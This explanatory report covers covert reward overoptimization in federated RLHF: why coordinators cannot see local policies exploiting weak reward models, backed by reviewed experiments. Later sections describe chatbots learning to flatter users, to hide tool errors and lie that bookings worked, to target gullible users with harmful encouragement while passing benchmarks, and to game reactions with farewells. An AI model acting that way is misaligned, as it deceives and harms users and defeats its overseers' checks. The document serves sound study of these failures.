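# Covert overoptimization of local reward models in federated RLHF

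## How federated RLHF works and what the coordinator sees

Federated reinforcement learning from human feedback (federated RLHF) is a family of methods for fitting a language model to its users' preferences without gathering their conversations in one place. Ordinary RLHF collects people's judgements of a model's replies on a central server and trains the model towards replies that score well. The federated version moves part of this work to users' phones or to the computers of hospitals and companies. In its purest form, these devices send back only changes to the model's weights. The main attraction is privacy. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that preference data include what users asked as well as what they liked, and that training on such data without explicit consent may break European and Californian privacy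 law.

The same arrangement limits what the coordinator can see. Suppose a phone assistant occasionally shows its owner two draft replies and asks which is better. She tends to pick the fuller one and to avoid the one that contradicts her. A small model on the phone learns to predict her choices from a few hundred examples, and it picks up the simple pattern that long, agreeable replies are better. Every night the phone trains the assistant against that model's scores. The scores rise, and the replies grow longer and more flattering, until she is skimming three paragraphs to find the time of a train. The firm behind the assistant, which acts as coordinator, receives a file of weight changes from her phone and has to distinguish that phone from one that really has learned its owner's tastes.

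The case is invented, but researchers have built every piece of the machinery.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF starts from pairwise comparisons. A person sees a prompt x with two responses and marks the better one, which most people find easier than giving marks out of ten. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each response y has a hidden worth r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their worths:

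P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no prediction. Comparing raw scores from different phones therefore reveals little.

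A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Training minimises the sum of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over M comparisons, where y_w is the response the person chose and y_l is the one she rejected. In the federated setting, a client (a device or organisation that holds private prompts and feedback) can fit a local reward model to its own comparisons, and M is then the number of comparisons one user was willing to answer. The formula does not distinguish qualities she values from qualities that happened to accompany her choices.

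The next step is to train the language model, called the policy, which is a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training maximises this score, called the proxy reward. The true preference is what the user would favour on full consideration, and no part of the system can access it directly.

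A policy that chases the proxy without restraint can wander into strange text that happens to score well. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Training can limit the divergence either by applying a penalty of β per nat or by capping it at K nats.

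The optimal policy for this objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reward model on the phone adds half a point for length alone. With β = 1, the optimal policy raises the odds of a long reply over an equally good short one by a factor of about 1.6. With β = 0.1, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. A stronger penalty reduces the effect of the reward model's errors, but it also reduces the effect of everything the model got right in the same way.

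Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges that solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, as β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt. Training can then fit the policy directly to the recorded comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, without a separate reward model.

### Averaging, and the FedRLHF algorithm

Federated learning is older than RLHF for chatbots. Google introduced it in 2016 to train one model on data spread over many devices (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). Its basic algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), runs in rounds. A coordinator, the server in charge of the shared model, picks some clients and sends them the current weights. Each client trains for several steps on its own data and returns the result. The coordinator takes a weighted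 mean of the results, often giving more weight to clients with more data, and starts the next round from that mean.

*FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) puts reinforcement learning from feedback inside this loop. One round of its algorithm with N clients goes as follows.

1. The coordinator broadcasts the policy weights θ_t to all clients.
2. Client k copies those weights and samples a batch of behaviour from its local policy in its own environment. For the phone assistant, this means writing replies to the owner's prompts.
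3. The client collects human feedback H_k on the batch.
4. It computes a shaped reward, R_k = R_k^0 + λH_k. Here R_k^0 is an intrinsic reward that does not depend on the user's opinion (a score for fluent text, say), and λ > 0 sets how much the feedback counts.
5. It estimates the direction in weight space that would raise the expected reward, and takes a step of size η in that direction.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has taken τ local steps, each time sampling afresh from the policy as it now stands.
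7. It subtracts the weights it received from the weights it has reached, and uploads the difference Δ_k. This is the policy update.
8. The coordinator adds the plain average of the updates to the shared model: θ_{t+1} = θ_t + (1/N) Σ Δ_k.

After the last round the algorithm returns either the final weights or their average over all rounds.

The exploitation can happen in steps 2 to 6. The client updates its local policy on its own reward signal τ times before any other client's update can counteract the effect. Each repetition samples from a policy that earlier ones have already shifted towards high scores. If long replies scored well on the first pass, the policy produces more of them on the second, which training then reinforces.

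Fan and colleagues do not specify the source of H_k. It can be the user's reaction itself or the output of a local reward model. In their film-rating experiment, they used simulated feedback to train a reward model on each client. They also leave the choice of local learning method to the implementer. The algorithm as written includes neither a reference policy nor a β, so any KL penalty has to come from that method. Their theory assumes that feedback never exceeds some maximum size. This limits the reward for a single reply but not how often the policy can receive it, so an assistant that gets the top score for every padded answer stays within the bound.

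Fan and colleagues note that clients may keep some locally tuned weights for personalization. The owner of such a phone uses a partly local policy. If that policy has learned to exploit a flaw, the owner is affected whatever the average over all phones looks like.

### Who holds the reward

*Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to 29 September 2026, distinguishes FedRLHF, which federates the policy, from methods that federate the reward model instead. This difference determines how much the coordinator can see.

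In FedBis, the simpler of two methods from Wu and colleagues, each client trains a binary selector rather than the language model. The selector is a classifier that takes a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The coordinator averages the clients' selectors, then has the language model write several responses to each of the coordinator's own prompts. It uses the averaged selector to pick the better response in each pair and runs DPO on these synthetic comparisons. A refinement, FedBiscuit, groups clients with similar preferences, which requires the coordinator to collect their training losses too. The selector can be as wrong about length and flattery as any reward model, and Wu and colleagues warn that the language model may learn to "cheat" it. But the coordinator supplied the prompts and can read the responses, so it can see if they become long-winded.

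*FGRPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps policy training on the clients and is aimed mainly at reasoning tasks. Each client trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to each prompt, then reinforces or discourages each response according to how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's mean. The objective includes a KL penalty. Along with its new weights, the client uploads its mean reward over the last few local steps. The server keeps a running baseline of each client's past reports and weights the client's contribution by its improvement over that baseline. Under this scheme, the phone in the example would report its proxy reward, which is going up.

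*APPA* (2026) describes a hybrid design in which the server sends the policy's answers to groups of clients, each group returns a reward for every answer, and the server trains the policy on a combination of those rewards. The clients' preference data stay private, but the server has both the answers and their rewards.

FedRLHF, FedBis and FGRPO as published all let the coordinator inspect what each client uploads. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that prevents this by showing the coordinator only the sum of the client updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two phones want to send 3 and 5 for some weight and their shared number is 40, the server receives 43 and −35, learns nothing useful from either, and still gets the correct sum of 8. Working protocols draw the random numbers from a range so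 large that each upload looks like pure noise, and they have extra steps to handle phones that drop out halfway. Individual updates can reveal the data behind them. Daly and colleagues explain that Google adopted secure aggregation because the devices could not trust the server, which otherwise had direct access to every client's upload. Yang and colleagues point out that hiding individual updates also makes it harder to validate what clients contribute.

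| Design | Prompts | Outputs during training | Reward scores | Individual updates | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stays local, policies averaged (FedRLHF) | Client only | Client only | Client only | Client and coordinator | Coordinator and clients |
| FedRLHF with secure aggregation | Client only | Client only | Client only | Client only; coordinator gets the sum | Coordinator and clients |
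| Selectors averaged, policy trained at the server (FedBis) | Users' prompts: client only. Training prompts: coordinator | Responses users compared: client only. Policy's responses: coordinator | Users' choices: client only. Selector's choices: coordinator | Each selector: client and coordinator | Selector: coordinator and clients. Policy: coordinator |
| FedBis with secure aggregation | As without | As without | As without | Each selector: client only; coordinator gets the sum | As without |
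| Local training with reward reports (FGRPO) | Client only | Client only | Single scores: client only. Mean per round: client and coordinator | Client and coordinator | Coordinator and clients |
| FGRPO with secure aggregation | Client only | Client only | As without | Client only; coordinator gets the weighted sum | Coordinator and clients |

The rows with secure aggregation are inferences from how the protocol works. Secure aggregation is awkward to combine with FGRPO because the coordinator needs each client's reported reward before it can weight that client's update. The client would have to report its reward, receive its weight, scale its own update and then mask it, and the coordinator would still see the mean rewards.

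FedRLHF clients do not upload their rewards, so a coordinator would not have the round-by-round reward curves that Fan and colleagues plot for every client. The experimenters had that data because they simulated all the clients on one machine.

The coordinator can still ask the averaged model any question. Without secure aggregation, it can also reconstruct a client's entire policy by adding that client's update to the weights it sent out. It doesn't have the owner's actual questions, the reward model that scored the answers, or any feedback from the owner on whether she is better served than last month.

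### What the failure is

For client k, let P_k be the expected proxy reward of its policy and U_k the expected satisfaction of the user's true preference. Both usually rise early in training. Overoptimization is training past the point where U_k starts to fall while P_k keeps rising. It is covert when the coordinator's whole view of the client (the update, or just a sum containing it, plus any reward report) would be about as likely if both P_k and U_k had risen. If the client has no reward model and uses recorded user feedback directly, that feedback is the proxy and the same definition applies.

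Overoptimization starts when U_k peaks, not when U_k drops below its starting value. An overoptimized policy can therefore still be better than the one the coordinator sent out, because at first it has lost only some of its earlier improvement.

The overoptimization is "covert" only in the sense that the coordinator cannot see it. The phone is following the protocol, unlike in a poisoning attack, where a client deliberately sends a harmful update. The language model does not need a plan to deceive anyone, because ordinary gradient steps on a faulty score are enough to cause the failure. The phone's owner can see the effects in the three paragraphs in front of her, but she may not know that her own past choices produced them, and she may go on choosing the longer draft.

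Whether overoptimization is covert also depends on the design. In FedBis, the coordinator has access to the policy training, so it could see the policy exploiting the selector if it looked. In FedRLHF, the coordinator receives no outputs or scores from the training. In FGRPO, it receives a score, but this is the same score the policy is exploiting, so it could make the coordinator more confident in a client whose policy is overoptimized.

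As of October 2026, no publicly documented experiment or incident shows the whole failure. Researchers have measured parts of it separately, and connecting those parts requires inference.

### Whether anyone runs this

A brief search on 7 October 2026 found no firm that has publicly deployed federated RLHF on a language model. This is only weak evidence that no firm uses it, because firms seldom publish how they train their assistants and the search did not cover each company's papers individually.

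Federated learning is already widely used. Daly and colleagues at Google, writing in September 2026, list next-word prediction, emoji suggestion, text selection and smart replies on Android, along with Apple's speech recognition for Siri and its QuickType keyboard. Hospitals have trained models this way on medical records, and banks on payment data. None of these uses is described as RLHF. One obstacle to federated RLHF is model size. Google's earlier system computed gradients on the device, which limited how large a model it could train, and Google has so far used its new system for models of up to 10 million parameters. The GPT-2 model that Fan and colleagues trained in simulation has 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

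Firms train on the reactions of real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Meta, fitted a reward model to signals such as emoji reactions from people using a product, and they describe that feedback as sparse and occasionally adversarial. Federated RLHF would keep this kind of feedback on the device, but the paper is not evidence of a federated deployment.

The new Google system may also change what "federated" means. Devices now upload encrypted training data, and the training runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor where outsiders can verify which program is running. The operator sees only the results that program releases. If a firm ran RLHF in such a system, the phone would no longer do the training, so the limit on model size would ease. The prompts, replies and reward scores would be stored in the firm's own data centre,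 but its engineers could read them only if the published program released them.

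## How a policy overoptimizes a reward model trained on little data

A reward model trained on one person's choices can be fairly accurate about replies like those she compared and badly wrong about the rest. Training the policy moves it towards the highest-scoring replies, some of which are unlike any she judged. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the usual course in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Early in training, a high proxy reward corresponds to real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where the score mostly reflects superficial traits.

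Comparisons from one person cover very little of a reward model's feature space. A common kind of reward model turns a prompt and reply into a long list of numbers, called features, and takes their weighted sum, using learned weights. The list has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3 (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Fitting the weights to comparisons between pairs of replies amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two replies' features.

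Suppose the phone's reward model has 768 fixed features and the owner answers 50 comparisons. The 50 difference vectors from her answers span at most 50 dimensions. The weights can change along the other dimensions, at least 718 of them, without changing any prediction about her 50 pairs, so the model's starting weights and the details of the training algorithm determine their values there. A pretrained model probably does better than this count suggests, because pretraining tends to pack much of what matters about a text into relatively few directions. But nothing keeps the policy within the dimensions she influenced. It writes new replies, and training reinforces any that score well, even if the high score comes from dimensions her answers did not affect.

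### Noise and extrapolation

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply a standard classification of its forms to reward models. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, which comes from noise. Let X be a reply's true worth and let the proxy score be X̂ = X + Z, where Z is independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected worth of a reply with score x̂ is

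E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction is the share of the score's variance that reflects real worth. Suppose X and Z both average zero and the noise has three times the variance of the true worth. A reply that scores 2 then has an expected worth of 0.5, and one that scores 4 has an expected worth of 1, so the owner gets only a quarter of the increase in score as real improvement. As Gao and colleagues point out, with this kind of noise alone, true worth would still rise steadily with the score, so the noise cannot explain a fall.

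True worth falls only if the relation between score and worth changes as the policy moves, which is called extremal Goodhart. Suppose every reply the phone's owner compared was between 20 and 80 words long, and she usually chose the longer one because it answered more of her question. The reward model learns to raise the score a little for each extra word, which works well enough up to 80 words. It still does this at 400 words, where the extra length only makes the answer harder for her to find. Gao and colleagues also use length as their example, and they report seeing optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the decline in their experiments.

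Length can be a misleading sign of quality even within the range she judged, because she chose the longer drafts for their content, and padding makes a draft longer without adding content. Gao and colleagues call this causal Goodhart and expect its effects to look much like those of noise.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true score rise and then fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. This does no harm, because the proxy still ranks the replies correctly. An error matters when it favours replies that the policy can learn to produce. Some of these may be very close to what the starting policy already produces, so a small change in behaviour can be enough to exploit the error.

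### The measured curves

Measuring the fall with human judges would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

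They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes n replies and the proxy picks its favourite. The divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The alternative was reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score, the results fitted two curves:

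best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly the gain erodes. Their values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting policy.

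The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at log d = a/b − 1, where the gain is b·d.

The location of the reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, the peak comes at about 20 nats when b = 0.4, but at 7.4 nats when b = 0.5. These coefficients are only illustrative, but in the experiments the same value of a worked for reward models of every size, while b was larger for smaller models. A reward model small enough for a phone would therefore tend to give an early peak.

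The curves also show how far past the peak a policy can be optimized and still be better than the original. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the peak distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence, if the formula holds that far out.

The scores of individual replies are much more erratic than the averages. One test prompt was the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" from 10 replies, and that reply had a gold score of 0.48. Its choice from 100 replies was a sentence about a tornado, which had a proxy score almost four times as high but a gold score of −0.34. Its choice from 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge reply. A phone's owner sees individual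 replies like these, so she would have trouble spotting a decline in the average.

Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several KL penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, as ending training early would have done. At a given divergence, the penalized runs reached higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a fixed β cannot protect every client, because the right stopping point depends on the quality of each client's reward model.

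Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, although Gao and colleagues tried only those two sizes.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A model that gives every pair even odds has an average loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686, while training on 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and did not improve the gold score after optimization. A phone with a few hundred comparisons could not make up for the shortage by training on them longer.

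### A divergence budget that depends on the data

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget.

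The theory assumes a simplified setting in which each possible reply has an independent true worth, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each reply is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. When p is high, comparisons made on one prompt are useful for many others. Two limits apply to any policy in this setting.

- A policy that has moved K nats from the reference policy can gain at most s√(2K), however good its information is.
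- M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and on average no more than 2pM of them are candidates for a given prompt. The policy has no information about any other reply, so it can do no better than choose the best of these. The best of m normal draws beats the average by roughly s√(2 log m), and the exact limit in the theory is s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The lower of the two limits determines the gain. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the preference data, and a larger one lets the policy move further than the data supports.

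They tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, made 300 pairs of replies for each, and varied M from 600 to 300,000 pairs by changing how many prompts they used. For each trained proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score. They also tried a method that reweights sampled replies to approximate the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

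With noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. But a line in log M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different. When Aouad and colleagues added random errors that changed about a third of the labels, the √(log M) line explained less, 95% to 96%. These results are good evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence that they follow √(log M) rather than log M. The experiments measured the height of the peak, while the rule for choosing K comes from the theory.

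The table applies the rule K = log(pM) to three amounts of data. The last column gives the n at which the divergence of best-of-n sampling equals the budget for p = 1.

| Comparisons M | Budget, p = 1 | Budget, p = 0.1 | Budget, p = 0.01 | Equivalent n for p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.9 nats | 1.6 nats | none | about 135 |
| 500 | 6.2 nats | 3.9 nats | 1.6 nats | about 1,400 |
| 50,000 | 10.8 nats | 8.5 nats | 6.2 nats | about 136,000 |

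A thousand times as much data less than triples the budget at p = 1, and it raises √(log M) by only two thirds.

A budget of 3.9 nats still allows a large change in behaviour. Suppose a fraction q of the reference policy's replies to a prompt have some trait, and a new policy writes only replies with that trait, in the same relative proportions as before. The new policy's divergence from the reference policy is log(1/q). If one in ten of the assistant's original replies was long-winded, making every reply long-winded takes only 2.3 nats. A budget of 3.9 nats, or log 50, is enough to take a trait from one reply in 50 to every reply. The budget limits only the size of the change, so the reward model still determines which traits become more common.

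### Why these budgets are optimistic for a phone

The case p = 1 assumes that every reply in the owner's comparisons is a candidate answer to every prompt, but her choice between two drafts about train times has little bearing on a letter of condolence. The true value of p for a phone is unknown, and Aouad and colleagues treat it as a stylized measure of overlap. If p were 0.1, the budget for 50 comparisons would drop to 1.6 nats, and if it were 0.01, the formula would give no budget.

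The rule is also near the top of the range that the theory allows. Aouad and colleagues construct a favourable case to show that policies can achieve gains of this order. In this case, the comparisons cover every pair within a small set of replies, and the gain stops growing at about log(p√(2M)) nats, which is 2.3 nats for 50 comparisons at p = 1.

The construction also assumes an ideal proxy, which scores each reply at its expected worth given the comparisons, so a reply with no evidence for or against it gets an average score. When a policy optimizes such a proxy, its expected true reward levels off once the information runs out, but does not fall. But a neural network trained on 50 comparisons may give some unfamiliar replies very high scores. So log(pM) is better understood as a limit on what the data could support than as a distance the policy can safely move.

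None of the three cases at p = 1 falls wholly within the range of the experiments. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons, so 50 and 500 comparisons are below the range. Best-of-n with 8,192 replies reaches about 8 nats, so 10.8 nats is above it. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies or use human labels. A phone owner who changes her mind from week to week may be a harder case than a gold model with random errors added.

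However, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and that its true reward peaked at a higher number of nats. A phone that trains by reinforcement learning might therefore pass 3.9 nats before its true reward peaks. The right number depends on the training method as well as on M.

The budget of 3.9 nats for 50 comparisons is based on the best possible use of the information in them. Gao and colleagues instead measured how much information their training procedure extracted, so their finding that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons are close to guessing does not contradict the theory. The fitted lines of Aouad and colleagues also include a free constant, so a good fit between 600 and 300,000 comparisons does not imply any gain at 50. The 2,000-comparison threshold may be lower for the stronger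 pretrained models available now. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models did not cross the threshold much earlier, but they were unsure of this result because it contradicted some of their other internal results.

If the phone's reward model performs close to chance, the useful budget is close to zero. Its scores would still rise during training, because a policy can learn to increase almost any score, even one unrelated to the owner. She would gain almost nothing at the start, and her satisfaction could soon begin to fall.

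### How little data one client has

At one comparison a day, a phone owner would need about five and a half years to reach 2,000. A hospital or company with many staff could reach that number much sooner, but its data would mix the preferences of many people.

Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, describe how clients with sparse data can fail to learn individual preferences. In the method they start from, clients jointly train a selector, as in FedBis. Each client also learns a probability distribution over short vectors that represent its user's tastes, and the selector's choice depends on the vector. A penalty keeps the distribution close to a generic default. When a client has few comparisons, the penalty outweighs their evidence and the distribution reverts to the default, a failure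 called posterior collapse. In the experiment, half the clients had only comparisons about helpfulness and half had only comparisons about harmlessness, yet the two groups' vectors remained mixed throughout training.

Koo and colleagues then divided the task among more clients. GPT-4-class models judged the trained policy's replies against those of the original model. With 10 clients, a 2-billion-parameter policy trained with the basic method won 66.8% of comparisons on helpfulness and 89.2% on harmlessness. With 100 clients, it won 53.3% and 80.4%. The helpfulness win rate also fell, from 73.2% to 60.2%, with the researchers' improved method, which lets clients use information from one another.

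The paper attributes the decline partly to each client having less data, but the experiment cannot isolate this cause because the share of clients taking part in each round also fell, from half with 10 clients to a tenth with 100. The evaluations used at most 30 samples each, and the paper does not report how many comparisons each client had. The server trained the policy, so the results concern the quality of the learned preferences and do not show a local policy exploiting them.

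Posterior collapse, unlike overoptimization, makes a model ignore what is particular to the user and fall back on general tastes. A local reward model without such a penalty may treat chance patterns in the user's few choices as strong preferences, which gives the policy more errors to exploit. Both problems come from having too little evidence about one person.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

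Switching to DPO does not prevent overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, used seven values of β for each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

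As divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. When β allowed a wide divergence, the policy performed best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. With GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score, the reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

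DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its training data can also leave some directions undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible replies. Suppose the phone's owner prefers A to B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday, and never sees C. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. If the reference policy gave them equal probability, the loss is lowest when they remain equal. A policy that writes A and B half the time each achieves this minimum, but so does one that gives A and B the same tiny probability and almost always writes C.

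Length was again an easy pattern to learn. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a reply's length predicted the change in its probability during DPO training. The relation was strongest in the smallest model, and stronger when β kept the policy close to its starting point. Keeping a small model on a phone close to its starting point would limit the total change but might leave more of that change tied to length.

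A phone that tracks only its own training statistics could train its policy past its peak win rate without detecting it. With DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at predicting preferences was strongly related to its win rate. With IPO, accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models were better at both.

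## What happens when the reward is the user's own feedback

A phone can also use its owner's reactions as the reward instead of a reward model's scores. She might give a thumbs-up, edit a draft, or continue the conversation. In the FedRLHF algorithm, the feedback term H_k then comes directly from her. She reacts to each reply herself, so no model has to predict how she would score an unfamiliar one. But the policy can still learn to produce replies that get good reactions whether or not they help her.

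### Her rating, her considered view and the log

Suppose the phone's owner has quarrelled with her sister and asks the assistant whether she was in the wrong. It tells her she had every right to be angry, and she taps the thumbs-up. A month later, with the quarrel still going, she may wish it had told her to apologise. The phone's log contains one positive mark next to the message. That mark is the proxy reward, and her considered view is the true preference. Her opinion of the answer when she rated it can differ from both.

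Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested almost this situation in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight turns with a chatbot. Half got a version that endorsed their actions, and half got one that did not. People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in two further experiments, where 1,605 people imagined being the person whom online voters had found at fault in a dispute. The researchers did not ask participants weeks later whether they stood by their ratings, so we can only infer that they would have changed their minds.

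The feedback log also introduces errors. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on emoji reactions, report that users put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The training data counted every message without a heart as a negative example, whether the reader was annoyed, satisfied or busy. Users also tended to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, so a heart partly recorded that the chat was over. A message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one.

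Hearts do carry some information about satisfaction. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But continued use is ambiguous too, since an assistant that takes three messages to find a train gets more use than one that takes one. Edits are ambiguous as well. If a user sends a draft unchanged, the draft may have been good, or the user may have been in a hurry.

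### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of what a policy learns from such feedback, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training that behaved well in almost all their tests. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each iteration, they labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both sets with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled good or bad and does not need pairs. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

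The researchers built four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a better rating than an honest one.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking through a tool that returns an error | Hiding the error | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
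| Advice on trying something risky | Getting the user to try it, since users who did were happier later in the conversation | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations and became more extreme with further training. It also emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

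Real users would not all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, and the others rated it badly. Each user had a short profile, like the notes an assistant keeps in its memory. The profiles suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still giving the others appropriate advice.

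The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even when no profile mentioned gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both groups, the only clue to a user's type was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

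Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity. Making ordinary safety data up to three quarters of the training mix improved benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm. The researchers also had another model screen out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer people away from making them.

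The experiment involved no real people, and some of its settings are artificial, such as a booking tool that always fails. The experimenters chose the 2% figure, so it is not an estimate of how many people rate this way. Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of users to reward harmful replies in some situations, which seems a modest assumption.

### Two cases with real users

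Later evidence from real users concerns milder behaviour. Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that gave different weights to hearts. The reward came from a model fitted to the hearts, not directly from users, but they then tested each version on live users with at least a million prompts. The moderate version got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive version got 28% more. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive version, which sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to a user typing gibberish. Scores from a separate helpfulness model fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive version.

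The team had checked beforehand that its reward model did not favour long replies, and reply length hardly changed, but the policy exploited the farewells instead. Even with a million prompts per version, the moderate version's gain was barely statistically significant, so an individual phone could not detect a change of this size in its own log.

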